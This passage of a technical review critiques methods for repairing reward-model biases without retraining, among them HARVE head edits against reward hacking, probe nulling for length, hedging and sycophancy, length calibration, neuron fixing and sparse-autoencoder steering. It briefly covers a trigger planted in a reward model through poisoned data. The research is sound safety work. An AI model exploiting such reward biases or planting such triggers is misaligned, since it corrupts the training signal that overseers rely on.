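| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 53.2% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 85.5% | 1.25 |
| InternLM2-reward (1.8B) | 58.9% | 61.1% | 62.5% | 78.9% | 1.10 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 46.5% | 50.6% | 54.3% | 82.9% | 1.25 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 75.1% | 76.2% | 76.9% | 92.4% | 1.25 |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 67.9% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 90.3% | 2.50 |
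| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM (8B) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 71.5% | 87.0% | 1.75 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 65.9% | 72.5% | 73.6% | 84.4% | 1.10 |
| InternLM2-reward (20B) | 73.2% | 73.6% | 75.4% | 88.4% | 1.60 |
| Average | 62.3% | 68.0% | 69.6% | 86.2% | |

The largest gain was on GRM-Llama-3.2, where the edit raised the score by 36.4 points and the better fine-tuned version raised it by 7.8. On RM-Mistral the gains were much closer, at 22.4 points for the edit and 16.6 for the better fine-tuned version.

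HARVE's average is 24.0 points above that of the unmodified models and 16.6 above that of 5:1 fine-tuning. In the text of the paper, however, Liu and colleagues give these gains as 21.1 and 13.7 points. Both figures are about 2.9 points too low, perhaps because they came from an earlier set of HARVE results averaging about 83.3%, but the paper does not explain the difference.

The text and the table differ on other results too. In the text, the smallest gain is 10.5 points, for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1. In the table, that model gains 18.5 points, and the smallest gain is 15.2, for the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2. The text also reports that all eight models improve on non-target patterns, but in the table three of them get slightly worse. HARVE leads on the target patterns in both sets of figures, but anyone citing the size of the lead should say which set they used.

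Liu and colleagues also tested whether the hacking directions simply capture a polished style. They estimated a style direction by comparing the longest and shortest quarters of the gold responses outside the target patterns. This direction overlapped with the hacking directions (mean cosine 0.40). Removing only the style direction lowered the target score by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the part of each hacking direction perpendicular to style raised the score by 5.3 points, and removing the whole hacking direction raised it by 16.7.

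The researchers conclude that reward hacking comes from directions that interact. But the gold-preference rate could produce this result without any interaction, because it changes only when the gold response overtakes the hacked one. Suppose style and the rest of the hacking direction each add 0.5 to a hacked response's lead, and other differences subtract 0.2. The hacked response then leads by 0.8. Removing either part leaves it 0.3 ahead, which counts as no improvement, and removing both puts it 0.2 behind. The experiment still shows that a style edit alone would be a poor repair for these patterns.

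### Was it a fair test of fine-tuning?

Liu and colleagues show that HARVE outperforms one light fine-tuning recipe, which they applied unchanged to models from 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters. Their conclusion that HARVE outperforms fine-tuning is broader than this result. They report no search over learning rates, and the rate they used, 5 × 10⁻⁶, is low for LoRA, where rates around 10⁻⁴ are common. With Adam, the usual training algorithm, an update moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at most. If they used Adam, 177 updates could have moved a LoRA parameter by only about 0.0009.

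Most of the fine-tuned models seem to have barely begun to learn. Of the 277 target pairs for Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, the unmodified model ranked 208 correctly and the 5:1 version ranked 213. For the larger InternLM2, the count rose from 202 to 208 out of 276. But with the same recipe, RM-Mistral improved from 188 to 234 out of 277, so fine-tuning on these pairs can work well. A learning rate that suited RM-Mistral but was too low for the others would explain this pattern, although some models may also be harder to change with so few examples.

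The larger mixture matched or beat the smaller one on the target patterns for every model, even though it added only general pairs and kept the same benchmark pairs. General pairs do not seem to teach these patterns by themselves. As a control, *RewardExplainer* trained FsfairX and RM-Mistral only on general pairs from the same Skywork dataset. The number of legal test pairs ranked correctly, out of 548, hardly changed, going from 414 to 412 for FsfairX and from 433 to 434 for RM-Mistral. The improvement more likely came from training for 50% more updates, which the extra general pairs also brought. If so, the runs stopped before the models had learned what the 157 benchmark pairs could teach them.

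HARVE also benefited from tuning, since Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each model. Their style experiment roughly shows how much this mattered, because in it they removed the full hacking directions without tuned strengths, apparently at α = 1. The average gain was still 16.7 points, more than twice the 7.3 points from 5:1 fine-tuning. But fine-tuning gained more on RM-Mistral (16.6 points against 13.0) and slightly more on FsfairX (14.0 against 13.8), the two models for which the researchers later chose the largest values of α. On the other six models, untuned removal comfortably beat fine-tuning.

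The choice of score matters even more. The target score counts only the patterns HARVE was built to fix, but the fine-tuned models were trained on all eight legal patterns, so their results on four or five of those were left out. A fairer score would count every legal pattern that had training pairs. By that score, the eight models average 76.9% before repair, 81.6% after 5:1 fine-tuning and 87.7% with HARVE, and HARVE's lead over fine-tuning falls from 16.6 points to 6.0.

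HARVE's edit had little or no lead over fine-tuning on RM-Mistral and FsfairX, the two models where fine-tuning had a substantial effect. The fine-tuned RM-Mistral ranked 499 of the 548 legal test pairs correctly and the edited one 488, while the two versions of FsfairX tied at 473. Over all 967 test pairs, HARVE was ahead by two pairs on RM-Mistral and five on FsfairX.

Because the study did not test last-layer retraining, it also doesn't show why the edit did better. HARVE changes the head using a formula, while the LoRA runs change the backbone using gradient updates. Fitting a new head to the same 157 pairs would help show which of these differences matters. If the new head matched HARVE, the advantage would come from changing the head, and the hacking directions would add little. The experiment would take little compute, because the backbone only has to process each response once.

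Liu and colleagues also don't report confidence intervals or repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds. This matters most for RM-Mistral, where HARVE's lead on the target patterns is only 16 pairs out of 277. Its leads on the other seven models range from 10.9 to 28.6 points, which is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test pairs.

Even with these objections, a head edit can improve the scores on a weakness much more than a short LoRA run with default-like settings when only a few dozen examples of that weakness are available. For the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2, an edit using 21 fooled pairs raised the target score from 73.2% to 88.4%. It is unknown whether a well-tuned LoRA run on the same data would match the edit, but the results for RM-Mistral suggest that it would on some models.

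### Indirect comparisons

Later work allows a rough check. *RewardExplainer*, which appeared in September 2026 and shares two authors with HARVE, retrained FsfairX and RM-Mistral on a different kind of data and tested them on RewardHackBench. The training pairs all came from the Skywork dataset rather than RewardHackBench, and their rejected responses were rewritten to include superficial cues that these reward models might favour. The paper has no results for HARVE, so the two methods can only be compared by using the unmodified models as a common baseline.

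Over the whole test set, this retraining raised the gold-preference rate of FsfairX by 7.6 points and that of RM-Mistral by 8.5. HARVE's gains on the same models come to 7.0 and 9.4 points. The two papers report slightly different scores for the unmodified models (70.2% against 71.8% for FsfairX, for example), so differences of about a point mean little. On the legal patterns, where HARVE had training examples, it improved both models by 8.4 points, while retraining improved them by 4.0 and 2.7. Most of the gain from retraining came from the LLMBar patterns.

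Wang and colleagues compare their reweighted training data with SteerRM, another training-free method, which suppresses features found by a sparse autoencoder. They test on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the correct one. Sun and colleagues report that SteerRM improved accuracy there by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. The largest gain in their main set-up was 10.3 points, on the Llama-based Tulu-3-8B-RM.

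One version of the reweighting, applied to a reward model built from Gemma 2 9B, gained 14.2 points on the hard part but lost 14.0 on the easy part, where the more elaborate answer is correct. A version with finer-grained targets gained 10.2 points on the hard part and lost 5.6 on the easy part. SteerRM's result on Tulu was nearly identical, with a gain of 10.3 and a loss of 5.5.

The match is less informative than it looks because Wang and colleagues compared their average over five training runs with SteerRM's strongest main result, which came from a model with a different backbone and different training. They also computed their data weights from losses on RM-Bench, so their method was tuned directly to the benchmark used to evaluate it.

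## Removing bias directions from hidden states

In HARVE's legal pairs, the two responses often differ in several ways at once, so a higher gold-preference rate does not show which preference the edit removed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein et al., ICML 2026) offers cleaner tests by changing one attribute of an answer at a time, such as its length or tone. It also checks how an edit affects the reward model's good judgements as well as its bad ones.

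Mechanistic reward shaping is the probe nulling described earlier, which gives the same scores as editing the head. A probe is the direction between the mean hidden states of answers with and without an attribute. The edit strength α is 1 unless stated otherwise.

The tests cover five reward models. Three of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, share a training recipe but start from different language models. AllenAI-Llama-8B comes from another developer, and the DeBERTa model, from 2023, is older and much weaker. Most of the questions come from four public sets: GSM8K (school maths), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA and BigBench. These questions already have answer keys, and most of the contrasts come from fixed templates, so the probes need no new preference labels.

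### Length

For the length test, Fein and colleagues used the concise and padded maths solutions described earlier. The wrong solutions were about as long as the concise correct ones. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Concise, before edit | Concise, after | Padded, before edit | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
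| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The edit worked as intended, even though DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. On concise solutions the model did no better than chance, so it could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones. It reached 83.7% only because it preferred longer solutions and the correct one was longer. Had the researchers padded the wrong solution instead, the same preference would have lowered accuracy. After the edit, padding makes almost no difference, and both columns show that the model cannot judge the maths.

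The four newer models have the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B picked the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was padded. The edit recovered most of that loss, but Skywork-Llama-8B gained only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. The same formula helped both DeBERTa and the newer models because a projection at α = 1 removes a preference regardless of its sign.

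Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' bias to overcorrection, since the models' developers curated the training data to stop them favouring length. That is plausible, but these models also differ from DeBERTa in size and architecture, and the experiment cannot separate the causes. On the ordinary responses in RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models, all four still tended to score longer responses higher, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, so it is too broad to say that they penalise length. They may instead penalise padding, which is reasonable unless the penalty outweighs whether the answer is correct.

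### Hedging

The hedging probe compares "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Before the edit, the accuracy penalty for hedging a correct answer averaged 22.6 points, ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. After the edit, it was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. On GSM8K, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one in 26.5% of cases before the edit and 68.1% after.

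The edit that produced this gain also made the four newer models more likely to prefer needless hedging in correct answers. An ideal reward model would prefer the plain version of a correct answer and the hedged version of a wrong one. On the GSM8K questions that they ranked correctly, these models preferred the plain version of the correct answer at least 99.9% of the time before the edit, but only 59.9% to 73.6% of the time after it.

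The remaining preference between plain and hedged answers varies with whether the model ranked the question correctly. On GSM8K, the newer models preferred the plain version of the correct answer for 44.6% to 60.8% of the questions they ranked wrongly, and more often for those they ranked correctly. Fein and colleagues conclude that every edited model prefers directness when it is right and hedging when it is wrong. That holds for the averages over the four question sets, but Skywork-Qwen-8B still preferred the plain version for 60.8% of the GSM8K questions it ranked wrongly.

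The hedging direction probably also overlaps with real signs of quality. In one of the Skywork models, removing it shrank the average score gap between good and bad responses on RewardBench2 from 20.2 to 5.2, and hedging alone is unlikely to account for three-quarters of that gap. Accuracy on the benchmark changed by less than a point in all three Skywork models, so they still ranked responses about as well as before. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, smaller gaps mean less confident preferences, and a policy in training responds to the size of the scores as well as their order.

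A different projection might limit this loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a method that removes a concept linearly while preserving the covariance between the hidden state and a chosen label. If the label is correctness, SPLINCE could remove hedging and keep more of the quality signal.

Across all the edits for length, position and hedging, average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell by less than a point. Fein and colleagues tested whether the loss stayed below five points, which is a lenient standard because about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard. The largest loss among the newer models was 1.9 points, from removing the length direction in AllenAI-Llama-8B.

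### Sensitivity to edit strength

Fein and colleagues varied α in only one experiment, on stated confidence. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer to each question and recorded which version a reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model should favour high confidence on questions it ranks correctly and low confidence on the others. The edit removes one direction for each of the three levels. The table gives the rank correlation between the preferred level and whether the model ranked the question correctly.

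| Reward model | Unmodified | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

At α = 1, the edit doubled the calibration of Skywork-Qwen-8B and cut that of Skywork-Llama-8B by almost two-thirds. The researchers suggest that a badly biased model favours high confidence everywhere, so removing the direction exposes useful information the bias had hidden. In a better-calibrated model, they suggest, confidence already informs the scores appropriately, so the same edit removes useful information. They also report that every model improves significantly at some edit strength, but the rise from 0.350 to 0.353 for Skywork-Llama-8B is well within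 the margin of error of about 0.009.

At α = 1.5, the three Skywork models lost almost all calibration. At this setting, the edit reverses the average preference at half its original size, so these models probably favoured the same low level of confidence on nearly every question.

HARVE's target scores don't collapse this way at higher strengths, because a reversed preference counts as a success on its matched pairs. With stated confidence, whether the reward model should prefer the more or less confident answer depends on the question, so a reversed preference is as bad as the original bias. Anyone using such an edit would need separate labelled questions to choose α for each model.

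### Position

Reward models can also favour an answer because of its place in a list of options. Fein and colleagues put the correct answer in each of four positions and measured how much accuracy varied between them. For DeBERTa, the standard deviation averaged 22.3 points over the four question sets, and the edit reduced it to 6.4. For the four newer models, it averaged 7.0 points before the edit and 6.3 after. A similar test with the options in running text also gave mixed results. On GSM8K, the edit reduced DeBERTa's gap between first and last place from 37.2 to 8.7 points, but reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's only from 18.2 to 16.2. The researchers class position among the biases that a linear edit can fix, but most of the evidence comes from DeBERTa, the oldest model.

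### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy here means favoring a user's wrong answer. Fein and colleagues added "I think the answer is X" to questions whose answers a reward model had ranked correctly without the hint. When the hint was wrong, the models scored the user's answer higher 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of the time.

Deference may not explain all of this effect. A correct hint should have left DeBERTa's accuracy at 100%, but it fell to 60%, so changing the prompt is enough to disturb the model's rankings. AllenAI-Llama-8B shows deference more clearly, because it preferred the correct answer 99.6% of the time after a correct hint but the wrong answer 58% of the time after a wrong hint.

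The researchers built the probe by comparing answers that repeat the user's suggestion with answers that give a different option, then removed this agreement direction at α = 1. In the table, harmful agreement means accepting a wrong hint on questions the model had ranked correctly, and helpful agreement means accepting a correct hint on questions it had ranked wrongly. The figures are simple averages over the four question sets.

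| Reward model | Harmful, before edit | Harmful, after | Helpful, before edit | Helpful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

Harmful agreement fell by 5.6 points on average and helpful agreement by 24.1. Wherever harmful agreement fell among the 20 combinations of model and question set, helpful agreement fell too. AllenAI-Llama-8B had the worst result, with helpful agreement falling by 53.8 points and harmful agreement by 1.8.

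Part of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If a reward model cannot identify the right answer on its own, a correct hint from the user is its only basis for preferring that answer, so an edit that removes the influence of hints must also remove that help. DeBERTa's padded solutions are a similar case, but Fein and colleagues rightly counted the drop in accuracy there as a success.

A model that ignored hints would keep its original rankings and score zero on both measures. Harmful agreement in the edited models still averaged 38%, so much of the hint's influence must reach the score through routes this probe missed.

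### Can a better probe isolate sycophancy?

The probe may have failed because of the examples used to build it. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, ran a similar experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that writes answers, not a reward model. He estimated a direction from cases where the model agreed or disagreed with a user, then used it during generation to push the model towards disagreement. On topics where the model had endorsed two contradictory opinions, agreement fell by 89%. Agreement with correct factual statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by 14% from a similar starting level. The model's hidden states distinguished the two kinds of agreement, but the estimated direction overlapped with both.

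*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) estimated separate directions for agreeing with false claims and agreeing with true ones in generative language models. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the two directions were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine was about 0.07, and adding one direction to the hidden states changed that kind of agreement with little effect on the other. From layer 30 onwards, the directions partly realigned.

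The main tests used simple sums and factual questions that the model had been shown to answer correctly, but Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the separation also held on harder prompts without that filter and in free-form, multi-turn conversations. If reward models behave the same way, the last hidden state is a poor place to edit sycophancy, and a middle layer would be better.

An older experiment on reward models comes closer to a working repair. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear classifier to detect sycophancy from hidden states in layer 16 of a reward model, using about 400 labelled examples. They then subtracted a multiple of the classifier's output from the reward. A classifier trained only on matters of opinion had penalised all agreement, so they added questions with known answers and labelled agreement as sycophantic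 only when both the user and the assistant were wrong.

Using the penalty to select answers reduced sycophancy in feedback on poems. There is no correct verdict on a poem, so this test could not show whether the penalty also reduced agreement with users who were right. The labels address the problem Fein and colleagues ran into, but it is still unknown whether they solve it.

### Writing style

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 responses, they compared the text's probability under one language model with the median of nine others, then correlated this relative probability with the reward. Across ten language models, the average absolute correlation was only about 0.1 for each reward model. The largest was 0.37, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores and relative probability under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which corresponds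 to about 14% of the variance in the reward rankings.

The researchers suggest that reward models learn to reward styles that were common in their training data. But the scores of DeBERTa, a reward model, also correlated most highly with text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and DeBERTa is older than Qwen2.5, so it cannot have learned that style from Qwen2.5's answers. The analysis does not control for quality, so the responses that are probable under Qwen2.5 may just be better. The researchers expect that no single linear edit would remove the style bias, because it is mixed with content and depends on the prompt. They report no attempt to remove it.

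### Simple and complex biases

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position low-complexity biases because they can reduce them by removing a direction. They call agreement and style high-complexity biases. These labels alone only restate which edits worked and add an assumption about style. To support the distinction independently, they ran iterative null-space projection on pairs of groups of hidden states and measured how well a linear classifier could separate the two groups before and after the first direction was removed. They report the AUC, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance level. The ranges cover the five reward models.

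| Groups to separate | AUC at first | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Padded and concise | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and plain | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| One list position and the rest | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Writing styles | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with wrong and with right users | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

These results do not separate the categories well. Style and position are both moderately detectable at first and nearly undetectable after one removal. In DeBERTa and Skywork-Llama-8B, style is easier to detect than position.

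If a linear classifier's score falls to near 0.5 after one direction is removed, that is also weak evidence that the bias is simple. With two groups, equalising the means is enough to stop every linear classifier from telling them apart, in the sense that *LEACE* defines, and removing a single direction does that however complicated the concept is. Iterative projection may need more rounds, but only because it takes its directions from trained classifiers instead of the difference in means.

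The agreement row measures something different from the other rows. The sycophancy probe separated agreement from disagreement, while the classifier in this row had to separate agreement with wrong users from agreement with right ones. Its poor performance helps to explain why the edit failed. If the last hidden state barely distinguishes the two kinds of agreement, a linear head cannot reward one and penalise the other. The classifier's performance does not show how easily an edit could remove agreement altogether.

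Another explanation is that biases resist correction when they are tied to good qualities and to each other. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so an edit that changes the reward for length could also change how much the reward model encourages sycophancy. But supposedly simple biases can have such ties too, as the hedging direction's large share of the score gap shows.

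An edit is more likely to work when the attribute should never affect the score. Padding and list position should not change which answer wins, so their effect should be zero, although the position edit did little for the newer models. Agreement with the user should count when the user is a better source than the reward model, and hedging should count when the answer is doubtful. A fixed edit to either of these can therefore only reduce one kind of error by increasing another.

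HARVE's edit against hedge stripping has the same trade-off, and its edit strengths above 1 may well produce more needless hedging than Fein and colleagues found at α = 1.

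## Correcting neurons, learned features or final scores

Head editing and probe nulling both change how the last hidden state becomes a score. Other training-free repairs either adjust the score after the reward model produces it or change the activations in earlier layers, from which the remaining layers compute a new score.

### Subtracting a length bonus from the score

The length penalty subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character, so an answer 1,000 characters longer than the other answer loses one more point. In the autumn-leaves example, a length difference of 16 characters would be enough to reverse FsfairX's wrong ranking.

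One length-penalty constant can't suit every reward model, because some models score good and bad answers half a point apart and others 20 points apart. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, had five language models answer the same prompts normally, in detail and concisely, and measured how much each language model's win rate changed with the instruction. For the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, this measure was 37.8% with a length penalty whose constant was wrong for it, and 11.8% with their own method.

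That method, post-hoc calibration, estimates the length bonus from the reward model's own scores. It assumes that a score is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(length of x).

To find b, the researchers take a large set of responses that the model has already scored and average the scores at each length. If true quality does not depend on length, any trend in these averages must come from the bonus. They then subtract the average for a response's length from its score. The method requires no preference labels.

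Few responses have exactly the same length, so the researchers use locally weighted regression. For a response of length ℓ, they fit a straight line to the scores of responses with similar lengths by choosing β₀ and β₁ to minimise

Σ wⱼ(rⱼ − β₀ − β₁ℓⱼ)².

The weight wⱼ is close to 1 for responses with lengths near ℓ and falls to 0 at the edge of the neighbourhood. The line's value at ℓ is the estimated bonus. A few more rounds of fitting give less weight to responses with unusual scores. Because each length gets its own line, the estimate can follow a bonus that rises steeply among short responses and then levels off, which a fixed penalty cannot do.

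Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2. Before calibration, the absolute rank correlation between score and length averaged 0.293. The length penalty reduced it to 0.209 and the regression to 0.023. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.93 points with the regression alone and by 3.11 points when the researchers applied the length penalty first.

The regression removes the correlation between length and score. The accuracy gains are weaker evidence of better judgement, because the shorter answer is correct in 60% of RewardBench's pairs and 90% of those in its Chat Hard subset. The researchers also tried multiplying the estimated length bonus by a constant before subtracting it, and the average gain was largest at 1.4. Like an edit strength above 1, that setting reverses the preference for longer answers, which helps on a benchmark where the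 shorter answer is usually correct.

The regression can also attribute score differences between prompts to length. A reward model only has to rank answers to the same prompt, but the regression pools answers to all prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 characters, both scoring 1, and another has answers of 1,900 and 2,000 characters, both scoring 3. Length makes no difference to the score within either prompt. A straight line fitted to the four points still rises by about 0.11 for every 100 characters, and subtracting it gives the shorter answer to each prompt the higher score.

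### Fixing neurons at a typical value

Shinoda and colleagues, who work at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, intervene inside the network. Their method, causal intervention for reward models (CIRM), targets five features of style that a program can count:

- the number of characters
- the number of paragraph breaks
- the number of exclamation marks
- the number of bold-type markers
- the share of the response's tokens that also appear in the prompt

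A neuron here is one of the numbers a layer computes. The researchers run 500 validation examples through the reward model and record every neuron's value at the last token. For each feature, they calculate its rank correlation with every neuron, then select the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest. When the model scores a new response, they set each selected neuron to its median over the validation examples.

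The method borrows an idea from causal inference, the controlled direct effect. Let m(x) stand for the values of the selected neurons on input x. An ordinary comparison between two responses measures the total effect, which includes whatever passes through those neurons:

r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂)).

The controlled direct effect holds the neurons at the same values m* for both responses:

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*).

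For example, suppose a score is twice the answer's accuracy plus the value of one neuron that tracks length. A short correct answer has accuracy 1 and a neuron value of 0, so it scores 2. A long wrong answer has accuracy 0 and a neuron value of 3, so it scores 3 and ranks higher. If the neuron is fixed at its median value of 1, the correct answer scores 3 and the wrong one scores 1.

The choice of median matters in a real network, where later layers combine the neurons non-linearly, but not in this example, where the same constant goes into both scores and cancels. Shinoda and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero and copying one response's values into the other, but medians gave the best benchmark results.

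The controlled direct effect excludes only the influence of length that passes through the selected neurons. If other neurons also track length, the influence that passes through them still counts as "direct". The selection rule also ignores how much a neuron affects the score, so it may pick neurons that track length closely but barely change the score. Most of the selected neurons are in early layers. If the researchers hold them fixed only at the last token, where they measured the correlations, later layers can still get information about length from the other tokens.

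A search over values of k selected 21,500 neurons (1.7% of the total) in GRM-Gemma2, a reward model with 2 billion parameters. In FsfairX, the study's other reward model, it selected only 1,900 (0.085%).

### How the corrections compare on RM-Bench

Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with the length penalty and the regression on RM-Bench. The more elaborate answer is correct in the benchmark's Easy part and wrong in its Hard part, while both answers have the same style in its Normal part. A reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on all three. The last column of the table gives Easy accuracy minus Hard accuracy, so a value near zero means style has little effect.

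| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.43% | 75.74% | 49.82% | 38.61 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.39% | 77.11% | 59.55% | 22.84 |
| FsfairX | Regression | 59.64% | 74.13% | 80.07% | −20.43 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 88.95% | 75.74% | 49.04% | 39.91 |
| GRM-Gemma2 | None | 86.68% | 71.47% | 45.68% | 41.00 |
| GRM-Gemma2 | Length penalty | 84.00% | 71.56% | 51.25% | 32.75 |
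| GRM-Gemma2 | Regression | 69.52% | 70.20% | 66.96% | 2.56 |
| GRM-Gemma2 | CIRM | 86.18% | 71.87% | 47.59% | 38.59 |

On FsfairX, the regression raised Hard accuracy by 30 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 29. The edited model is more accurate when the correct answer is the plain one, so the regression overcorrected, replacing a preference for elaborate answers with a smaller preference for plain ones. Pooling the prompts may have caused this, although the study does not test that explanation.

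The same method nearly closed the gap between Easy and Hard on GRM-Gemma2, cutting it from 41 points to less than 3, and raised overall accuracy by about a point. Accuracy on Easy fell by 17 points, which Shinoda and colleagues count as a harmful trade-off. But much of that lost accuracy had come from the bias itself, as with DeBERTa's accuracy on padded maths solutions.

The researchers claim that CIRM reduces bias without such a trade-off, but the results in the table suggest that it simply changes very little. On FsfairX, Hard accuracy fell slightly, from 49.82% to 49.04%, and the gap between Easy and Hard grew. The researchers suggest that the search chose too few neurons in this model. On GRM-Gemma2, Hard accuracy rose from 45.68% to 47.59% and Easy accuracy fell by half a point, a small trade-off in the usual direction.

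CIRM's effects on RewardBench are just as small. The researchers split the benchmark by whether the correct answer has more or less of each feature than the wrong one. On pairs in which the correct answer was shorter, CIRM raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.93% to 78.02%. The length penalty raised it to 85.12% and the regression to 85.95%, but each lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs in which the correct answer was longer. On pairs in which the correct answer had fewer exclamation marks, CIRM raised FsfairX's accuracy from 71.13% to 72.16%. Judging by the percentages, this subset has 97 pairs, so the gain is one pair.

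CIRM made both models worse on pairs in which the correct answer had fewer paragraphs. FsfairX fell from 75.63% to 74.91% and GRM-Gemma2 from 90.68% to 89.61%. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the edits for different features interfere with each other, but leave this for future work.

A larger test gave similar results. The researchers measured how often the preferred answer was the longer one in the pairs that each reward model labelled for DPO. For FsfairX, this share was 63.19% before CIRM and 63.35% after, while the length penalty and the regression each lowered it to about 41%. For GRM-Gemma2, it fell from 54.85% to 51.71% with CIRM, 52.70% with the regression and 25.65% with the length penalty.

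The penalty's large effect on GRM-Gemma2 is surprising because the same penalty barely changed that model's RM-Bench results. Where the effect was large, the competing answers to each prompt came from a single language model, so their scores are probably closer together than those of the benchmark's correct and wrong answers. A penalty that is small on the benchmark could then outweigh every other difference between the answers. Policies trained on CIRM's choices improved on some chat benchmarks, even with FsfairX, but that model's length preference changed so little that the gain is hard to attribute to reduced length bias.

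### Editing learned features

A sparse autoencoder makes it possible to edit properties that nobody has defined in advance. It consists of an encoder, which turns a hidden state h into a longer list of feature activations z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximate copy ĥ:

z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = W_d z + b_d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term keeps ĥ close to h, and the second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Each column of W_d is the direction that one feature adds to the hidden state. A property such as flattery, which may be spread over thousands of numbers in h, can appear as one or a few active features in z, but the training objective does not guarantee this.

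*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, applies this tool to reward models whose rankings change when the wording changes but the meaning does not. The researchers altered pairs of responses by paraphrasing them, adding remarks that praised or criticised them, or using a trigger planted in one reward model through poisoned training data. On pairs about harmlessness that four reward models had ranked correctly, paraphrasing reversed between 31% and 53% of the rankings, depending on the model, and added remarks reversed between 27% and 76%.

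The study has two repairs, and only one of them avoids training altogether. Feature steering compares each feature's average activation on original and altered responses, and selects the 200 features that increase most. When the reward model scores a response, the edit replaces the hidden state in layer 12 with

h′ = ĥ + Σ (η − 1) zⱼwⱼ,

where the sum runs over the selected features and wⱼ is the direction of feature j. The main results use η = −0.001, which practically switches the features off. In the notation of head editing, this corresponds to α = 1.001.

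Residual correction leaves the reward model's own computation alone and adds a learned term to its score:

c = u·LayerNorm(z) + b.

LayerNorm rescales the activations, and u contains one weight for each of the 16,384 features. Gradient descent fits u and b on altered pairs for which the right answer is known, while the reward model's weights stay fixed. The loss pushes the correct response ahead by a margin of 1 and penalises any correction to the original pairs.

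The researchers kept only pairs that the reward model ranked correctly before the alteration and wrongly after it. Before the repair, accuracy is therefore 100% on the original pairs and 0% on the altered ones. In the table, "repaired" is the share of altered pairs that the repaired model ranks correctly, and "kept" is the share of original pairs that it still ranks correctly. The figures for paraphrases and added remarks are simple averages over the four reward models, but the trigger exists in only one of them. The factual questions come from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions.

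| Alteration | Type of question | Steering: repaired | Steering: kept | Correction: repaired | Correction: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Harmlessness | 33.6% | 84.9% | 36.4% | 92.7% |
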